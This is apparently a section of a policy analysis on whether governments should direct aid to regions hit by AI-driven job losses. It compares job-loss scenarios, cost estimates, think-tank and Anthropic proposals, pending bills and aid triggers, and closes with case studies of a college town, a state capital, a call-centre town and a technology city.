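| Scenario | Jobs lost | Unemployment rate if everyone keeps looking for work |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable office jobs, average region | 1,365 | 6.0% |
| Vulnerable office jobs, highest share | 2,415 | 7.4% |
| All widely exposed jobs, average region | 9,450 | 17.1% |
| All widely exposed jobs, 1.2 times the exposure | 11,340 | 19.6% |

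Local targeting suits the first scenario. The worst-hit region loses 77 percent more jobs than the average one, while most employers there and elsewhere are still hiring. EIG counts 30 million jobs lost nationally in an ordinary year, and a proportionate share for a region of this size would be about 14,000. A local college, a job centre and a few growing employers could plausibly cope with another 2,415 losses.

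In the second scenario, every region loses jobs heavily. The worst-hit region loses 11,340, but only 1,890 of those, or one in six, are beyond what the average region loses. Aid reserved for the worst-hit places would miss most of the people who need it, and a region that lured an employer from elsewhere would be taking jobs from a place almost as badly off. At Bartik's estimate of $40,000 a job for customised training, replacing the 20 million jobs that the country would lose would cost about $800 billion. His estimate also comes from programmes far too small to show whether training would work on that scale. Unemployment insurance, wage top-ups and national spending can reach every region at once.

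Even in the first scenario, the worst-hit region loses only 1.5 more jobs per hundred than the average region. The better reason to target it is that its clerks may have few other employers nearby.

### Offices instead of factories

Most of the older programmes that produced lasting gains left behind dams, sewers or factories, but a subsidised office leaves far less. If a government pays an insurer to open a claims office and the insurer later automates the work, the spending brings little lasting benefit. The insurer may also fill some of the posts with people who work from home in another state.

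But many of the most vulnerable clerks work for universities and state governments, which are unlikely to relocate. The Brookings report *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the public sector as an outlier because it makes staffing decisions so differently from companies. A public employer can choose to shrink slowly, an option mill towns lacked once their customers had switched to imports. If 8 percent of a university's clerks retire or quit each year and it doesn't replace them, half the posts will be gone in about eight years without layoffs.

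Shrinking slowly protects current workers but hurts the people who would have taken the 250 vacant posts. Those people are mostly younger and find it easier to go elsewhere, so this is probably a good trade-off if other employers are hiring.

### Better-educated workers

Cities with more graduates recovered better from the loss of manufacturing, and the best-paid factory workers lost almost nothing to Chinese imports in the long run. If AI mostly displaces graduates, more regions may recover without help. Graduates also move more readily, so aid that keeps them where they are is more likely to stop them from taking a better job elsewhere.

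But educated cities recovered by growing services such as software, finance and medical research, and AI could reduce the need for people in some of these. The clerks are also a different group. Molly Kinder, who studied their prospects at Brookings, is most worried about office workers without four-year degrees, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, a June 2026 newsletter on work and training. Kinder points out that America has an industrial policy to create infrastructure jobs for men who lost factory work, and asks what the equivalent would be for white-collar work. She suggests incentives for employers to keep their staff and a fund for white-collar apprenticeships.

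The first suggestion would pay some firms for workers they would have kept anyway. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, proposes similar tax credits in its *Economic Policy Framework* but warns that they can prop up unproductive firms. The credits would go to companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of laying them off. That condition should limit the waste, but officials would have to judge whether a role had really changed.

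### Losses that may come faster

After the China shock, most of the new jobs in exposed areas came more than a decade later. Dams, rail links and universities also take years to benefit a region. If AI removes a large share of a town's office work in two or three years, only a few policies can help in time, chiefly unemployment insurance, wage top-ups and short courses tied to actual vacancies. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the Biden administration's grants and subsidies to steer where firms invest were often too slow and bureaucratic for the technology race.

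The Washington Center for Equitable Growth proposes starting help before layoffs, once the risk of displacement becomes high. It suggests giving firms incentives to provide more than the 60 days' notice that federal law requires, and offering training to people in threatened occupations while they still have jobs. Workers would have to decide which warnings to believe, and some would retrain unnecessarily.

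AI might eliminate some of a region's office jobs every year for twenty years, since organisations are slow to change how they work. One large grant would be a poor response to such gradual losses. It would be better to have a local college that keeps revising its courses, which would still be useful if the losses came quickly or never came.

### Jobs that never appear

Brookings notes the worry about "missing jobs", which employers no longer offer. A programme for laid-off workers cannot reach the people who would have taken those jobs.

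A community college can help a 23-year-old whom AI has kept from getting a first office job, because enrolling doesn't require proof of a lost job. But that person may not live where the job would have been. If a graduate stays in Ohio because there is no job in San Francisco, aid to San Francisco won't reach them, and the Ohio town wouldn't qualify for aid under any measure of AI's local effect.

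Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new jobseekers who have searched for some time without finding work, wherever they live. The payments would begin only in a severe slump.

### Attracting jobs that AI can also do

Suppose a town spends $40,000 to create a job. If the job lasts twenty years, the town has paid $2,000 for each year of work. If AI takes over the work after five years, it has paid $8,000. The average American plant deal costs $120,000 per promised job, so the same change would raise the cost of each year of work from $6,000 to $24,000, even on the generous assumption that the subsidy brought the plant. This danger is new for office employers, because a town that lost one call centre could once reasonably bid for another.

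Officials can favour work that seems harder to automate, such as nursing, building and repair, where employers are already short of staff. But these jobs may not stay hard to automate for twenty years. *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025) says AI-powered robots lag behind language models but could cause even more disruption if they catch up. The report came out of a University of Notre Dame workshop, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation co-published it.

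Relying on a new industry is also risky. *The Job* describes colleges in California's Imperial Valley that have trained people for a local lithium industry since 2024, though most of the promised jobs have yet to appear. Valencia College in Florida limits this risk by teaching its optics technicians skills that defence and medical firms want now and chipmakers may want later.

If AI eventually does most work better and more cheaply than people can, choosing the right industry won't save a region's jobs. Anthropic accepts that retraining, job matching and help with moving might not restore full employment in that case, and suggests publicly funding teaching, care and other work where people may still be preferable. This work has to be done where the pupils and patients are, so funding it would act as place-based policy even if every region received the money. A clinic or bus line is also a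 safer investment than a subsidised office because its value to residents goes beyond the jobs it provides.

### What current proposals say about places

Support for place-based aid against AI job losses rests mainly on analogy. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that local programmes give workers an accessible route into better careers, even if the losses are dispersed. It names the Recompete pilot, the Build Back Better Regional Challenge and parts of the CHIPS and Inflation Reduction Acts as promising models, and wants them larger and more flexible. Those programmes are too new to have shown lasting gains, and the Center draws most on the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which mainly aided individual workers. Its November 2026 follow-up, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues that uncertainty about the speed or size of the losses does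 not justify withholding help now.

For areas that are growing but short of trained workers, Lee and colleagues recommend training and better matching of workers to local firms. For depressed areas, they would put economic development first, guided by good data on what could work in each place. This fits the older evidence that subsidies do more where many people are out of work. Lee and colleagues add that the best training programmes are hard to expand and need expensive support services. They suggest studying the federal Tech Hubs as a model for building up a regional industry.

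A Brookings report sorts policies into four types: "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" that would change the role of paid work. Aid to places is mainly a buffer, in the form of extra adjustment help for hard-hit industries and regions. The report cites as evidence the decline of heavy industry, which hurt the regions that relied on it. It also warns that training alone does not produce good jobs. A later Brookings article, *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, calls for targeted policies over sweeping ones. Another, *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* (November 2026), calls for states to build on skills, adoption of AI by local industry, and physical infrastructure, which is more a plan for growth than for recovering from job losses.

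Since the 1970s, big cities in North America and Europe have pulled ahead of smaller industrial towns, and Anderson and Westwood, in a paper for Britain's Productivity Institute, can easily imagine AI widening the gap. Exposure maps, by contrast, put technology cities at the greatest risk. Both could be right, because a city can lose many programming jobs and still gain most of the new work that AI creates, while a distressed town loses its few office jobs and gains nothing. Anderson and Westwood do not estimate how likely that is.

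They recommend that local leaders form open ties with political parties and build lasting institutions to deliver aid, so that a programme survives a change of government. Ties to parties make sense even for a policy that is supposed to be above politics, because technical merit alone is clearly not enough. Roosevelt's plan for more river authorities died in Congress, and the Commerce Department withdrew a round of Tech Hubs grants in 2025.

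*Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio* (Jick and Usher, 2026) presents the former steel city as a warning of what happens when the country stands idly by. The comparison fits a town with one large call centre much better than a university town, whose main employer will still be there.

Anthropic's framework has no aid for particular places. It sets out three tiers of response, for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above past peaks. Help with moving is part of its support for workers in badly hit industries. On wage insurance, it cites the encouraging American study by Hyman and co-authors and less encouraging ones from Canada and Germany. The economist Robert Litan also proposes insurance for workers, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings in October 2026. If losses turn out to be widespread, plans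 like these would suit the problem better than regional ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI, but its proposals include taxes that might fall on AI companies.

### Bills and money so far

In the United States, the money already committed is mostly for training. The federal government is offering $224 million for AI training hubs, ten in the first round, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Colleges, workforce boards and other institutions compete for the money in consortia. A place with well-organised colleges can therefore win funding over one with bigger losses, and Hoodline reports a warning that federal grants often go to large, established recipients.

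Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the nonprofit RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million and state partners in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its backers include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The partnerships are an experiment, and Connecticut and Maryland are among the country's richest states.

Several bills would go further. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would set up an AI Horizon Fund with money from the technology industry, and supporters say it would help communities as well as workers. A Senate bill from July, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, would create a temporary fund, with financing also tied to AI, to help workers, employers and training systems through changes caused by AI. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* would pay for community development grants and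 make it easier to help service firms, according to the tracker congress.wiki, but it concerns trade, not AI.

National training money can widen regional gaps. The *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026* would add $40 million a year to grants for people displaced by automation. According to congress.wiki's analysis, the act's emphasis on technology skills may not match what employers want in rural or declining areas, and those areas could fall further behind.

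A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly would create a $50 million AI Workforce Transition Fund for community colleges and other training providers. It would also make employers that receive state incentives report the layoffs they attribute to AI or automation, according to a summary by the UNC School of Government. That rule would at least let the state see whether it was subsidising firms that were replacing their staff.

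Eligibility for the European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund depends mainly on how many people lose their jobs, so a mass layoff caused by AI could plausibly qualify.

### What should trigger aid

A national unemployment rate cannot show where local aid should go. In the scenario where AI removes half of the vulnerable office jobs, the national rate would rise to about 6 percent and the worst-hit region's to 7.4 percent. Neither rate is high enough for Anthropic's second tier, so that region would get only the baseline help. State averages can also miss a struggling town when the state's capital is doing well.

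Comparing each region with the country has the opposite flaw. In the scenario with widespread losses, the average region loses 9,450 jobs and its employment rate falls from 70 to under 61 percent, but so does the nation's. The gap is zero and the region would get no aid. A sensible system needs two triggers:

- **Relative.** If a commuting area's employment rate falls by, say, one percentage point more than the nation's over two years, local aid starts.
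- **Absolute.** If the national employment rate falls by three points, longer unemployment insurance and wage top-ups start everywhere.

The thresholds are only illustrations. The employment rate is a better basis for them than unemployment, which leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The worst-hit region in the first scenario would only just pass the relative test, with a gap of 1.05 points. Surveys in small areas are too imprecise to detect so small a gap reliably, but the payroll reports that American employers file each quarter cover nearly every employee. Officials could also use these reports to count new hires under 25, which would help reveal jobs that firms had stopped offering. Notices of mass layoffs arrive sooner, and officials could use them to release emergency money while they wait for the payroll data.

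Lee and colleagues favour automatic triggers for another reason. Politicians who disagree about how bad AI's effects will be could still agree now on what to do if they are bad, and the aid would shrink again if the jobs came back.

### Must AI be the cause?

Governments could ask employers whether AI caused their layoffs. According to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, US federal law already requires firms with 100 or more employees to give notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, and several states are considering whether employers should have to disclose in those notices when AI was responsible. A federal bill, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, would, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, require employers to estimate what percentage of the job losses were due to AI, and would order a study of a rapid assistance programme.

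Answers like these are useful for research but a poor basis for distributing aid. A company that over-hired may prefer to blame AI, a practice critics call "AI washing". If workers laid off because of AI get extra help, a sympathetic employer has another reason to blame it. New York lawmakers have proposed taxing firms that replace workers or denying those firms subsidies, which would give employers a reason to conceal AI's role. Layoff notices also don't cover hiring freezes.

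Researchers could compare offices that adopted AI with similar offices that did not, and clerical jobs with other jobs in the same town. These comparisons should eventually separate AI's effect from that of interest rates or tariffs, but they need years of data. Brookings points out that every tracker still relies on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations exposed to AI. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends collecting data on AI adoption much more often, which would shorten the wait.

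Requiring workers to prove that AI caused their job loss would repeat the mistake of Trade Adjustment Assistance, but covering everyone who loses a job would be more expensive. The American wage insurance scheme cost $3,100 per eligible worker before savings. At that rate, covering 2,415 displaced clerks would cost about $7.5 million, while covering all 14,000 people who lose jobs in the hypothetical region in an ordinary year would cost about $43 million.

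The Washington Center for Equitable Growth suggests a compromise: workers in designated high-risk occupations would qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. A laid-off secretary would get help whether the cause was AI, a merger or a budget cut. Even if the region with the highest share lost all 4,830 of its vulnerable office jobs, the cost would be about $15 million. Someone has to keep the list of occupations up to date, and people just outside it will feel cheated.

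The cause still matters for deciding how long aid should last and what it should buy. Helping sound employers keep their workers for a year makes sense if a town's offices are cutting staff because of a recession, but the same aid only postpones the layoffs if AI has permanently taken over the work.

### A college town and a state capital

A town like Laramie, Wyoming, should start with its university. The university can shrink its clerical staff through retirements, give the remaining clerks priority for its other jobs, and retrain them itself. Nursing is an obvious choice for those willing to retrain, since hospitals are short of nurses, but medical secretary is a poor one because that job is also listed as vulnerable to AI. A 58-year-old secretary will probably prefer a wage top-up to two years of classes. A subsidy to attract a large firm makes little sense where unemployment is low,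 because the town has few workers to spare. Better transport to a larger labour market could help more, if one is within commuting distance.

A state capital such as Springfield, Illinois, has the same kinds of jobs, but the employer is the state, which writes its own rules. Many states already require human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether someone gets a health insurance benefit. Brookings classes these laws as brakes on automation, though they are often meant to protect consumers. They may save some jobs, and they are easier to defend than keeping clerks who have nothing to do. Keeping 500 unneeded clerks at $50,000 each would cost taxpayers $25 million a year, while wage insurance for all of them would cost about $1.6 million in total at the American scheme's rate. The state could spend part of the difference on jobs it struggles to fill.

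The danger in a capital is that one budget removes hundreds of jobs at once. A legislature that spreads the cuts over several years, and tells staff the schedule, gives the town's other employers time to hire the people who lose their jobs.

### A call-centre town and a technology city

The call-centre town most resembles the old mill town, so the older evidence applies best there. Officials should act before the closure. Birmingham's suppliers had five years to prepare before MG Rover failed, and a town whose call centre has stopped hiring has a similar warning. The better-tested ways to create jobs are grants to small firms that sell outside the area and training designed with employers who have agreed to interview the trainees. Wage insurance for the workers and a temporary national grant to the council would help in the meantime.

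Bidding for another call centre would probably be the worst use of the money. If few adults in the area had jobs even before the closure, and enough people live within commuting distance to staff a new employer, the town's case for a large public investment is as strong as any. If the town is a suburb of a thriving city, a bus route and some help with job applications may be enough.

The case for regional aid is weakest in large technology cities such as San Jose, because their engineers are better able to cope with layoffs and landlords would collect much of any subsidy. National unemployment insurance suits most workers laid off there. The old wage insurance program would have excluded many of them, because it covered only workers whose new jobs paid $50,000 or less.

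The city does have problems of its own. Its young graduates may be unable to find a first job, which apprenticeships could help with if employers take part. Cleaners, cooks and drivers depend on what the engineers spend, and they have far smaller savings. Tax revenue could also drop sharply, so the city would do well to publish scenarios for how AI might affect its finances, as New York City's comptroller has done.
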